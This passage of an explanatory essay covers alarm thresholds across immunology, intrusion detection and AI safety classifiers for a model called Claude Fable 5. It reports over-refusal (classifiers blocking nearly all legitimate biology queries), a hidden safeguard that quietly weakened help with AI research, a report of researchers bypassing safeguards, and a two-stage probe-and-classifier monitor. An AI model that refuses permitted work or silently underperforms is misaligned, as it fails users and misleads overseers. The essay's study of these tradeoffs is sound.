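3. Each cell subtracts *D* + *S* from its remaining lifespan and adds *D* − 2*S* to a running total, its context value *k*.
4. When its lifespan runs out, the cell reports *k* and the programs it recorded, and then starts again.
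5. At the end, each program receives an anomaly score, which is the sum of *k* over the cells that reported it, divided by the number of times they recorded it.

Step 4 imitates a dendritic cell traveling to a lymph node. A cell stops collecting at what *Dendritic Cells for SYN Scan Detection* (2010) calls its migration threshold. Strong signals use up a cell's lifespan quickly, so it reports sooner when there is plenty of evidence and later when there is little. The safe signal counts double, so *k* rises only when the danger signal is more than twice as strong as the safe signal.

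Suppose a monthly payroll program runs on a computer for the first time since the company installed a new defense. A few seconds later, an intruder's program starts scanning the network. The danger signal is how fast the computer sends data, and the safe signal is how steady the sending rate is. To keep the arithmetic short, the example has one cell with a lifespan of 100, which records each active program once per lifespan.

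| Seconds | *D*, each second | *S*, each second | *k* when the cell reports | Programs recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 10 | 40 | −140 | Payroll |
| 3–4 | 20 | 30 | −80 | Payroll |
| 5–6 | 40 | 10 | +40 | Payroll, scanner |
| 7–8 | 45 | 5 | +70 | Scanner |

In the first second, *D* − 2*S* is 10 − 80, or −70, and two such seconds give −140. The payroll program's score is −60, the average of −140, −80 and +40. The scanner's score is +55, the average of +40 and +70.

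Greensmith and Aickelin set the threshold at the average *D* − 2*S* per interval, multiplied by the average number of intervals in a cell's lifespan. Here that is −13.75 × 2, or −27.5. The scanner scores above the threshold and the payroll program below it, although both are new to the defense.

The payroll program avoided being flagged partly by luck. If it had run only during seconds 5 and 6, it would have scored +40, and the algorithm would have flagged it for being active at the wrong time. Repeated observation prevents this mistake only if the harmless program also runs when nothing is wrong.

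### Results on a real port scan

Greensmith and Aickelin tested the new version on a recording of a port scan, in which someone checks other computers for ways in. The recording contained about 25,000 program requests but only 38 measurements of the two signals, one per second. Each score below is the share of a program's records that came from cells with a positive *k*, which is an older measure. The algorithm flagged any program that scored above 0.69.

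| Process | Role | Original version | Deterministic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| nmap | Ran the scan | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| pts | Parent process of the scan | 0.901 | 0.830 |
| bash | Command shell, counted as harmless | 0.711 | 0.623 |
| sshd | Remote login, counted as harmless | 0.070 | 0.202 |

Both versions caught the scan. The original also flagged bash, one of the two harmless processes, while the new version flagged neither. That gives false-positive rates of 50 percent and zero, but two harmless processes are far too few for either rate to be reliable. Bash is also a doubtful example of an innocent program, since Greensmith and Aickelin call it a borderline case that helped make the scan possible. They say the algorithm had a low false-positive rate in an earlier study of botnets (networks of hijacked computers), but they do not give the rate.

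The threshold is also questionable because it comes from the ratio of the average danger signal to the average safe signal (15.0 to 21.8) in the same recording, which includes the attack. A defense in daily use would not have those averages in advance, and a small change in the threshold would alter how bash is classified.

A further experiment shifted the signals in time. The algorithm still classified the processes correctly when the signals arrived almost ten seconds late, but it made serious mistakes about both harmful and harmless processes when they arrived before the activity that caused them. The tolerance for delay is useful because damage normally becomes visible after the action that caused it.

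### A straight line and a moving average

Stibor, Oates and colleagues (2009) showed in *Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm* that the algorithm's signal processing, though described in biological terms, is a collection of linear classifiers. In the deterministic version, for example, whether *k* rises or falls depends on whether *D* is greater than 2*S*. On a graph of the two signals, the boundary between danger and safety is therefore a straight line.

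A single straight line can't separate some threats from normal activity. Suppose a web server normally has either many users and heavy traffic or few users and light traffic. Heavy traffic with few users would then suggest an attack, and so would light traffic with many users. If traffic is the danger signal and the number of users is the safe signal, the algorithm can catch the first kind of attack but will treat the second as especially safe. Adding more cells doesn't help, because their dividing lines are all parallel. Stibor and colleagues concluded that the algorithm was of very limited use for more complex problems.

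Some of the algorithm's developers accepted the criticism and asked whether the rest of the algorithm was worth keeping. *Quiet in Class* (Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues, 2013) compared it with a linear support vector machine, a standard method that learns the best dividing line from labeled examples. The comparison used 100 artificial data sets in which normal and abnormal periods alternated, with varying overlap between the two.

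The dendritic cell algorithm made fewer errors than the support vector machine alone. But when Gu and colleagues let the support vector machine combine its results over a period of time before deciding, it beat the dendritic cell algorithm. A fixed period worked better than one that varied with signal strength, as a cell's lifespan does. They warned that if standard parts keep outperforming the algorithm's own, "fixing" it by replacing those parts might leave nothing of the original.

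The result suggests that much of the algorithm's advantage came from waiting for several measurements instead of reacting to one, which a designer can do with a simple average. The experiment did not test how well the algorithm connects damage to a particular program, although this feature is the closest to Matzinger's idea and matters most to an innocent suspect.

Another objection is that someone has to choose the signals. The algorithm needs no training data, but it needs expert knowledge instead, as Gu, Greensmith and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *PCA 4 DCA*. In the port-scan test, the researchers already knew that a scan sends data quickly and steadily changes the pattern of traffic, and they chose signals to match. An attack that did its damage in some other way might not have affected those signals. Aickelin and Cayzer had foreseen that choosing a suitable danger signal would be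 the main difficulty.

Requiring signs of harm before responding is a reasonable way to avoid false positives. A bank cannot list everything its honest customers may do, but it can list many of the ways a thief would hurt them. That list will be incomplete, so the bank will miss more thefts.

### Second signals for people, logins and requests

The same approach could help an AI system that judges people or requests, if the operator can find a harm to watch for. The examples below are untested ideas.

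| Unusual event | Possible second signal | What waiting could cost |
|---|---|---|
| A program runs for the first time | It overwrites many files in a few seconds | The first files, unless the owner has backups |
| Someone logs in from a new country | They change the recovery address, then pay a new recipient | Private messages, and perhaps money |
| A user gives an AI agent attack commands | The agent starts to probe a computer the user does not control | A partial break-in |
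| A user asks an AI model about a dangerous pathogen | None that the company would see in time | Possibly many lives |
| A camera detects what may be a gun | The person threatens someone or fires | Possibly a life |

Waiting for signs of harm works best for the program and the login, because the early harm is small and the operator can observe it. A defender can reduce this harm further by planting decoy files that legitimate software has little reason to change, so that the first file damaged is one nobody needs.

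Waiting for signs of harm would also have helped Hugging Face, whose attack logs triggered the AI models' safeguards. Reading a log does not harm anyone's computer, so a defense that responded only when the model acted against another machine would not have interfered with the team's work. But an attacker can copy a model's answer and use it elsewhere, where the AI company cannot see what happens. A classifier that checks the answer as well as the request has more evidence, but it still cannot detect harm that occurs after the answer is copied.

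A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Take the invented system from the beginning of this subject, with 100 false alarms for every 8 real threats it catches. Let *F* be the harm of responding to an innocent person, and *H* the harm that a real attacker does before the second signal appears. If the second signal always follows a real attack and never a harmless event, waiting does less harm overall when

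8*H* < 100*F*

that is, when *H* is less than 12.5 times *F*. If locking an account costs an honest customer an hour of trouble, the bank should wait as long as a thief is likely to do less than about 12 hours' worth of damage first. The rarer real threats are among the alarms, the more early damage it makes sense to risk. Real second signals are less reliable than this, and the total also hides who pays. Waiting spares the innocent suspects at the expense of the attacker's first victims, who are part of the protected population too.

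When the first harm is irreversible, *H* can be so large that no plausible number of false alarms justifies waiting for that harm. A school cannot wait for a shot before responding, and a company cannot take back instructions for making a pathogen once someone has copied them. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado faced a similar problem, because the first damage from a real anti-radiation missile would have been a hit on them.

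Janeway's model is a better guide than Matzinger's in such cases. The body responds to some microbial patterns without waiting for damage, and it can do this safely because those patterns are absent from its own cells. A safety classifier could act at once on a short list of features that honest people almost never have, and require evidence of harm for everything else. The list has to be specific, unlike the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Some honest people, such as vaccine developers, will match even a careful list, and the defense will need other information to recognize them.

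Waiting for signs of harm can also let attackers who delay their damage go unnoticed. In Matzinger's account, a tumor that grows without causing damage gives T cells the first signal without the second, so the T cells that could have destroyed it die. Similarly, a machine that stopped watching unusual programs whenever they did no immediate harm would miss an intruder who broke in quietly and waited a month. The lack of a second signal is a good reason not to act against a suspect yet, but the defense should keep a record of the first signal in case damage appears later.

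## Setting the alarm threshold when real threats are rare

An operator has to decide how much evidence about a suspect is enough to act on. A sensible threshold depends on how many false alarms to expect and how much harm each one does.

### How many alarms are real

Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of real threats that the system detects, and *f* the share of harmless cases that it flags. Out of *N* cases, *bN* are real threats, and the system flags *dbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* cases are harmless, and the system flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of them. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives the share that are real:

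*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, applied to alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies it to a hypothetical small computer network with a couple of dozen users and a million logged records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day leave about ten records each, so about 20 of the million records come from these attempts.

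| Harmless records flagged (*f*) | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real, if *d* is 100% | Alarms that are real, if *d* is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 1% |

Even if a detector catches every hostile record and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, 98 percent are false. Catching a larger share of hostile records helps little, as the last two columns show. As a rule of thumb, an alarm is more likely to be real than false only if *f* is smaller than *b* times *d*, which here means flagging fewer than two harmless records in 100,000.

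Overall accuracy is no guide to setting the threshold, because a detector that never raised an alarm would still be correct for 99.998 percent of records.

The share of alarms that are false matters more than the total number. Axelsson found no experiments on how computer security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most would lose all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. Burglars have long exploited this, and a source from 1948 advised attacking a building during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Lowering a threshold can therefore cause a system to miss more threats in practice if the person who has to respond has stopped paying attention. One remedy is to check flagged cases a second time, because threats are much more common among them than among all cases.

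### Weighing a false positive against a miss

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm wastes a lot of effort, while ignoring every alarm makes the detector useless. A simple rule for choosing between these extremes is to compare the consequences of acting on a false alarm with those of ignoring a real one.

Let *p* be the probability that a particular case is a real threat, *Cf* the cost of a false positive and *Cm* the cost of a miss. If the operator acts, it makes a mistake only when the case is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*Cf*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pCm*. Acting is cheaper when *pCm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*Cf*, which rearranges to

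*p* > *Cf* / (*Cf* + *Cm*)

If a false positive and a missed threat are equally bad, the operator should act when a threat is more likely than not. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the operator should act whenever the probability of a threat is above 1 percent, and accept up to 99 false positives for each threat it stops.

The rule applies to each case, not to the average alarm. Suppose a bank's fraud filter raises 108 alarms, of which 8 are real, and a missed theft costs 20 times as much as freezing an honest customer's account. The bank should act when *p* is above 1/21, or 4.8 percent. On average, 7.4 percent of the alarms are real, so acting on all of them is better than acting on none. But if the 27 highest-scoring alarms include 7 of the thefts, the other 81 include only one, and the probability of theft in that group is 1.2 percent, well below the cutoff. Leaving those 81 accounts alone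 would let through one more theft, which costs as much as 20 wrongful freezes, but would prevent 80 wrongful freezes.

The rule assumes that correct decisions have no downside and that acting on a real threat prevents all the harm. The second assumption is often false, so *Cm* should include only the harm that acting would prevent. If an attacker can get the same answer from another AI model, refusing to give it prevents very little harm, however terrible the attack.

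### When a miss would be a catastrophe

A very large *Cm* can justify many false positives. Suppose that refusing an honest question about a pathogen wastes $10 of someone's time, while answering the wrong person could lead to an outbreak that does $100 billion of damage. The AI should then refuse if the chance that the asker would cause the outbreak is above a cutoff of about one in 10 billion. If one such question in 100 million comes from a person who would cause the outbreak, the AI company should refuse all 100 million. This would cost honest people $1 billion, a hundredth of the expected damage from answering.

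The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true figure were one in 100 billion, refusing everyone would do ten times as much harm as it prevented. No test could distinguish the two cases, because in either case a company could answer questions for years without an outbreak. The rule still helps show which assumptions a strict threshold depends on, and a company that sets such a threshold should state them.

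The rule also adds up costs without regard to who bears them. In this example everyone is a little safer, but the $1 billion cost falls on biologists, doctors and students. The cost may also not be a fixed $10 per refusal. A vaccine developer who gets a hundred refusals a week may drop a project, which also harms the people who would have received the vaccine. The company bears only part of these costs, mainly when customers leave, so it can easily underestimate *Cf*.

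### Releasing the brakes on T cells

Cancer doctors face a similar choice with drugs called checkpoint inhibitors, which block receptors that act as brakes on T cells. Nivolumab blocks PD-1 and ipilimumab blocks CTLA-4. With a brake released, T cells fight tumors better, but they also attack healthy organs more often. The effect is roughly like lowering an alarm threshold, because the drugs don't make T cells better at distinguishing a tumor from healthy tissue.

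The CheckMate 067 trial randomly assigned 945 people with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, to receive nivolumab, ipilimumab or both. The response and survival figures below come from *Long-Term Outcomes With Nivolumab Plus Ipilimumab or Nivolumab Alone Versus Ipilimumab* (Wolchok, Chiarion-Sileni and colleagues, 2021). The side-effect rates come from *Long-Term Survival, Quality of Life, and Psychosocial Outcomes in Advanced Melanoma Patients* and include only grade 3 or 4 effects, which are severe or life-threatening.

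| Percentage of patients | Both drugs | Nivolumab | Ipilimumab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors shrank or disappeared | 58 | 45 | 19 |
| Alive after 6.5 years | 49 | 42 | 23 |
| Severe side effects from treatment | 59.1 | 22.4 | 27.7 |

For every 100 patients, the combination produced 13 more responses and 7 more survivors than nivolumab alone, but 37 more patients had severe side effects, or about five for each extra survivor. The survival gain is uncertain because the researchers did not design the trial to compare those two groups, but the increase in side effects is clear. *Delayed and Concurrent Stereotactic Radiosurgery in Immunotherapy-Naïve Melanoma Brain Metastases* reports that side effects were the most common reason for stopping the combination, and lists diarrhea, inflammation of the colon and signs of liver damage among the common severe ones.

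Ipilimumab alone did worse than nivolumab alone on every row of the table. More harm to healthy tissue therefore does not always mean a better attack on the tumor, and it matters which immune checkpoint the drug blocks. Designers of machine defenses should likewise look for a better classifier before they accept more false positives to improve safety.

Some patients will reasonably choose the combination and others will not. *Harnessing Proteogenomics to Advance Precision Oncology* suggests the combination when the best chance of a response justifies the toxicity, and nivolumab alone when limiting toxicity is the priority. Patients can make this choice because they face both the side effects and the cancer. But when an AI company blocks a biologist's question, the biologist bears nearly all the harm of the refusal, receives a tiny share of the protection, and usually has no say in the threshold.

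### The wide safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as its most capable generally available model. A few approved organizations received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Safety classifiers checked Fable's conversations for content about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a competing model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice.

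Anthropic argued that this fallback was far better for users than a refusal. If so, it lowered *Cf*, which under the cost rule justifies intervening at a lower probability of harm. This reasoning applies only to people whose work the weaker model can do.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company chose a very strict threshold for its cybersecurity classifiers, setting them to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much wider than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model or its classifiers, because a minor jailbreak may unblock only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

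After the launch, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers should block, in four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
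| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response | Allow, apart from some errors |

"Dual use" means the same work can help both attackers and defenders. In July, the safeguards on commercial models blocked attack logs from Hugging Face's security team, even though what the team was trying to do falls in the benign category. A list of intentions is therefore a poor guide to what a classifier will do.

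Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. The delay would have affected everyone, whereas the broad classifier mostly affected people who work with biology.

### Five percent of sessions, and nearly all of biology

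At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Even at that rate, nearly all the affected sessions would come from honest users. If one session in 10,000 came from an attacker and the classifiers triggered in 4 percent of sessions, at most one triggered session in 400 could involve an attacker. The one-in-10,000 figure is invented, but it would have to be far higher to change the conclusion.

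The average also hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Another tester, Artificial Analysis, saw fallbacks in about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions.

A small unsigned test from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used harmless multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of 120 (36 percent), including every question on high-school biology. That rate mostly reflects which subjects the tester chose, and 120 questions are too few for precise rates. But the high-school biology result fits Anthropic's description of the launch settings.

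### A limit that users could not see

According to the *System Card* Anthropic published with Fable 5, the model also had safeguards that, unlike the others, would "not be visible to the user." These made Claude less effective at helping to develop advanced language models, for example at designing the systems that train them. Anthropic was concerned that recent models could speed up their own development.

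AI researchers objected strongly. One critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. The secrecy made the restriction worse, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was bad at the task or Anthropic had held it back, and might have drawn the wrong conclusion from an experiment. Users also could not report false positives they could not see, so a lack of complaints would have been little evidence that the safeguard was accurate.

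Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the apology, in which the company said it had made "the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers who used the model through their own software would receive a reason.

Anthropic's original argument for a hidden safeguard had some merit. Attackers who can see each block can reword a request until one version gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said that a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target and very few false positives. But each false positive does more harm when the safeguard is hidden, because the user does not know to try another model or ask for help. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the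 restriction on AI development entirely.

### Stricter in July

On June 12, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and gotten it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

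According to Anthropic, less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company still trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

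If Anthropic's tests are right, blocking this technique prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. The cost rule would then give little reason to accept more false positives. But the stricter classifier may have helped persuade the government to lift the controls, and a longer suspension would have hurt honest users much more than some extra fallbacks.

### What "85 percent fewer" measures

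On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic reported that, in its own testing, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent across its products.

That is a fall in the number of fallbacks, not in the false-positive rate. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, 900 of them harmless, and the new one flagged 150, 50 of them harmless. Fallbacks would have fallen by 85 percent, but harmless requests flagged would have fallen by 94 percent. Fallbacks would also fall if the classifier missed more dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but gave no miss rate, so readers cannot tell from the figure alone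 how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a looser threshold.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85 percent differently, as the drop since launch in how often the safeguards fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This is closer to a false-positive rate, but it covers only simpler questions. If the launch version had blocked nearly all of these requests, about 15 percent would still trigger a fallback. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) dropped the qualification and reported 85 percent fewer interventions for "medical or biology questions."

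Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company counts a false positive only when a classifier fires on content it was not supposed to cover. It therefore does not count an honest virologist's question about a vaccine, which is supposed to trigger the classifier, but someone trying to protect honest users should count it.

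### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.1, released in September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic expected users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Part of the expected drop came from a policy change that let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though still not write exploits for them. This change helps honest users, but it is not evidence that the classifier has become better at recognizing work that is still prohibited.

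The changes also had a commercial motive. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Lost business gives an AI company a reason to care about false positives, but customers who pay little may have less influence.

Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, so a missed attack could do more harm. Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

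Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, keeps the same basic arrangement. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. Developers who use the model in their own software have to set up the fallback themselves. Professionals whose work is affected can apply for verified access with adjusted safeguards. The page gives neither a false-positive rate nor a miss rate, so a biologist deciding whether to pay for the model would have to try it on ordinary work and count the fallbacks.

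## Checks that can stop an alarm before anyone acts

After a case crosses the threshold and raises an alarm, another check can still stop the alarm before anyone responds. The immune system depends heavily on such checks because the thymus lets many self-reactive T cells through. Immunologists call the controls on these cells *peripheral tolerance*. *Autoimmune Diseases* lists these controls as inactivation, deletion, suppression by other T cells, and the checkpoint receptors that some cancer drugs block.

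### T cells that recognize a target but do not attack

In Matzinger's account, a T cell that recognizes its target without receiving a second signal dies. Some of these cells instead survive in an inactive state called *anergy*. According to *Co-stimulatory signal deficiency impairs cytotoxic T lymphocyte function in tumor immune evasion*, anergic T cells can still recognize their target, but they kill poorly, fail to multiply, and make little interleukin-2 (IL-2), a protein that activated T cells release and that stimulates other T cells.

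A cell that misses this signal responds weakly when it meets its target again. Recognizing a target activates a protein called NFAT, which normally works with another protein, AP-1, to turn on the production of IL-2. If there is too little AP-1, NFAT tends to turn on a set of genes associated with this weakened state, called anergy.

Anergy also varies in degree. In *CD8 T Cell Sensing of Type I Interferon Impacts Anergy*, Haefke, Gröber and colleagues (2026) studied self-reactive killer T cells in the absence of infection. Cells that could not respond to type I interferon, a group of proteins best known for signaling viral infection, became anergic. But even the low background level of interferon let normal self-reactive cells multiply and keep some of their ability to attack.

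A security team could copy anergy by muting a detection rule that keeps flagging programs when nothing else looks wrong. The rule would still run and log its matches, but it could no longer quarantine a file by itself. Hofmeyr and Forrest's intrusion detection system deleted a detector if the operator did not confirm its alarm. Muting is safer because the team still has the log if the matches turn out to be real threats. But a patient intruder could still get a rule muted, much as tumors can make the T cells that recognize them anergic.

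### The discovery of regulatory T cells

Anergy works inside one cell, but other controls depend on *regulatory T cells*, which restrain neighboring cells. The first clue to their existence came when researchers removed the thymus from mice three days after birth. The mice developed a range of autoimmune diseases, although the researchers had expected a weaker immune system. In the early 1980s, the Japanese immunologist Shimon Sakaguchi injected T cells from genetically identical mice into mice without a thymus, and some of the injected cells seemed to protect them from autoimmune disease.

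Few immunologists were receptive to the idea of protective T cells. Other researchers had already proposed "suppressor" T cells, and the field had largely abandoned that idea when some of the evidence proved false, according to the Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025). Sakaguchi took more than a decade to find a way to distinguish the protective cells from other T cells. In 1995 he showed that they carry CD25, a protein that forms part of the receptor for IL-2.

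A second line of research began in the 1940s at a laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that was studying the effects of radiation. Some male mice there were born with scaly skin and a greatly enlarged spleen, and died within weeks. In the 1990s researchers found that T cells were destroying the organs of these "scurfy" mice. Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell, who worked at a biotech company, searched for the mutation responsible. They narrowed the search from the 170 million letters of the X chromosome to about 500,000, which contained 20 possible genes, and found the mutation in the last one they checked.

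Brunkow and Ramsdell named the gene *Foxp3*. In 2001 they reported that faults in the human version, *FOXP3*, cause a rare disease called IPEX. Two years later, Sakaguchi and others showed that the gene controls the development of regulatory T cells. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

IPEX shows how much damage T cells can do when nothing restrains them. *Clinical Heterogeneity of Immune Dysregulation, Polyendocrinopathy, Enteropathy, X-Linked Syndrome* followed 30 French children with the disease. Half had symptoms by six weeks. All of them developed diarrhea, half developed type 1 diabetes, and only 43 percent survived for ten years. The disease varies a great deal, though, and three boys remained stable without drugs to suppress their immune systems.

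### How regulatory T cells raise the bar

Tsyklauri, Chadimova and colleagues (2023) measured how much protection regulatory T cells give. They used mice whose insulin-producing cells made ovalbumin, a protein from egg white, and killed the regulatory T cells in some of the mice with a toxin. They then injected killer T cells that recognize ovalbumin, followed by dendritic cells carrying a piece of the protein to activate them. The injected T cells bypassed the thymus of these mice, so only the later controls could protect the mice.

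With 300 killer T cells, every mouse without regulatory T cells became diabetic, compared with a third of the mice with regulatory T cells. With 1,000 killer T cells, mice with regulatory T cells became diabetic too. Regulatory T cells therefore raised the number of self-reactive cells needed to start an attack, but did not make an attack impossible.

They seem to do this mainly by taking up IL-2. Activated T cells make IL-2 and need it to multiply, while regulatory T cells consume it without making any. When Tsyklauri and colleagues gave mice extra IL-2 while the killer T cells were becoming active, the mice became diabetic even though the number of regulatory T cells rose sharply. When the same kind of treatment ended before the killer T cells arrived, it had already enlarged the population of regulatory T cells, and most of the mice stayed healthy.

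Kumar, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Autoimmune disease*, report that patients may have a normal number of regulatory T cells, but that the cells' response to IL-2 fades too soon for them to suppress other T cells properly. A school district or a bank can likewise employ enough human reviewers but send them alerts too late or in a form they cannot judge.

Suppression also protects many tumors from immune attack, because they attract large numbers of regulatory T cells. Researchers are looking for ways to remove this protection.

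### Why one T cell is not enough

Levine (2014) explains with a short calculation why the thymus cannot prevent autoimmunity alone. Let *q* be the probability that a T cell which has left the thymus reacts to a particular body peptide. If there are *R* different receptors and *N* body peptides, the probability that no receptor reacts to any of them is

(1 − *q*)^(*RN*) ≈ *e*^(−*qRN*)

With about a million different receptors and reasonable values for the other quantities, this comes to about 1 in 10,000, which implies an average of about nine mistaken matches per person. If a single T cell could start an attack, almost everyone would have an autoimmune disease.

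Levine was commenting on *Quorum sensing allows T cells to discriminate between self and nonself* (Butler, Kardar and Chakraborty, 2013), which proposed that T cells decide collectively. T cells respond fully to IL-2 only when its concentration passes a threshold, which requires several activated cells close together. Biologists call this *quorum sensing*. Regulatory T cells make the quorum harder to reach by taking up IL-2.

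A quorum makes a small difference between two groups much larger. Suppose an average foreign peptide activates 20 of the T cells in a tissue. The thymus has deleted three-quarters of the T cells that react to the body, so an average body peptide activates only 5. If the numbers vary at random around these averages, the chance of a full response depends on the quorum as follows.

| T cells needed for a response | Response to a foreign peptide | Response to a body peptide |
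|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 3% |
| 15 | 90% | 0.02% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a thymus that deletes only some self-reactive cells can still be good enough. Raising the quorum from 10 to 15 prevents nearly all the remaining attacks on the body, but the immune system then fails to respond to one foreign peptide in ten.

Experiments give the idea some support. MIT's *Quorum sensing (Peripheral tolerance)*, a set of slides on the model, cites a 2018 study in which T cells clustered around antigen-presenting cells and multiplied only above a certain density, an effect that depended on IL-2. *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development* mentions an estimate that the quorum is at least 30 activated cells. These results show that T cells cooperate, but not how much of the body's tolerance depends on that cooperation.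 Regulatory T cells might account for much of that tolerance without a quorum. *Robust and Accurate Discrimination of Self/Non-Self Antigen Presentations by Regulatory T Cell Suppression* describes a model in which they let the immune system tell self from non-self even when T cells bind both about equally well.

Tsyklauri's experiment also exposed a weakness of quorums. The injected killer T cells all had the same receptor, so they all made the same mistake, and a thousand of them responding was no better evidence of a threat than one.

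### Five detectors and three votes

The same weakness affects machines. Suppose a defense has five detectors, each of which flags 1 percent of harmless cases, and it acts only when at least three of them agree. There are ten ways to choose three detectors out of five. If the detectors make their mistakes independently, the probability that exactly three flag the same harmless case is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.0000098

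A defense that raises an alarm only when at least three of its five detectors flag a case can raise fewer false alarms and catch more threats than a single detector. If each detector independently flags 1 percent of harmless cases, the defense raises about one false alarm per 100,000 harmless cases. If each independently catches 80 percent of real threats, the defense catches 94 percent. Requiring all five to agree would be a mistake, because the defense would then catch only 33 percent of threats.

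But if all five detectors make identical mistakes, the defense still flags 1 harmless case in 100, even with voting. Most real detectors probably fall between these extremes. Suppose all five wrongly flag the same 1 harmless case in 1,000, and the rest of their mistakes are independent.

| How the detectors make mistakes | False alarms per million harmless cases |
|---|---|
| Independently | 10 |
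| One-tenth of each detector's mistakes shared by all | 1,000 |
| Identically | 10,000 |

When the detectors share just a tenth of their mistakes, false alarms become a hundred times as common. Almost all of these false alarms come from cases that fool every detector, so adding a sixth or seventh detector of the same kind would hardly help.

Detectors trained on the same data can end up making the same mistakes. If five gun detectors learned from one collection of pictures that contained no students holding shiny bags, all five might mistake such a bag for a gun. Buying from five companies would not solve this if they all used the same public collection. A detector that uses a different kind of evidence, such as the sound of a shot, is more likely to make different mistakes.

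An operator can measure how often detectors raise the same false alarms by running them on cases known to be harmless. Two independent detectors that each flag 1 percent of these cases should both flag about 10 in 100,000. If they flag the same 300, their agreement is much weaker evidence of a threat than it seems. The operator should repeat the test for small groups of people, since detectors may make the same mistakes much more often about some groups than others.

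### A cheap screen and a stronger second check

Several detectors can also work in sequence. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe such a system, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It works in two stages:

1. A *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity, scores every exchange while Claude is writing its answer. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already done most of the computation.
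2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the request and the answer together. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses if the result is too high.

It is acceptable for the probe to be oversensitive because it cannot refuse anything by itself. In a month-long shadow deployment, which ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it act, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage. The second stage cleared about 99 percent of those, leaving 0.05 percent of all exchanges flagged for refusal.

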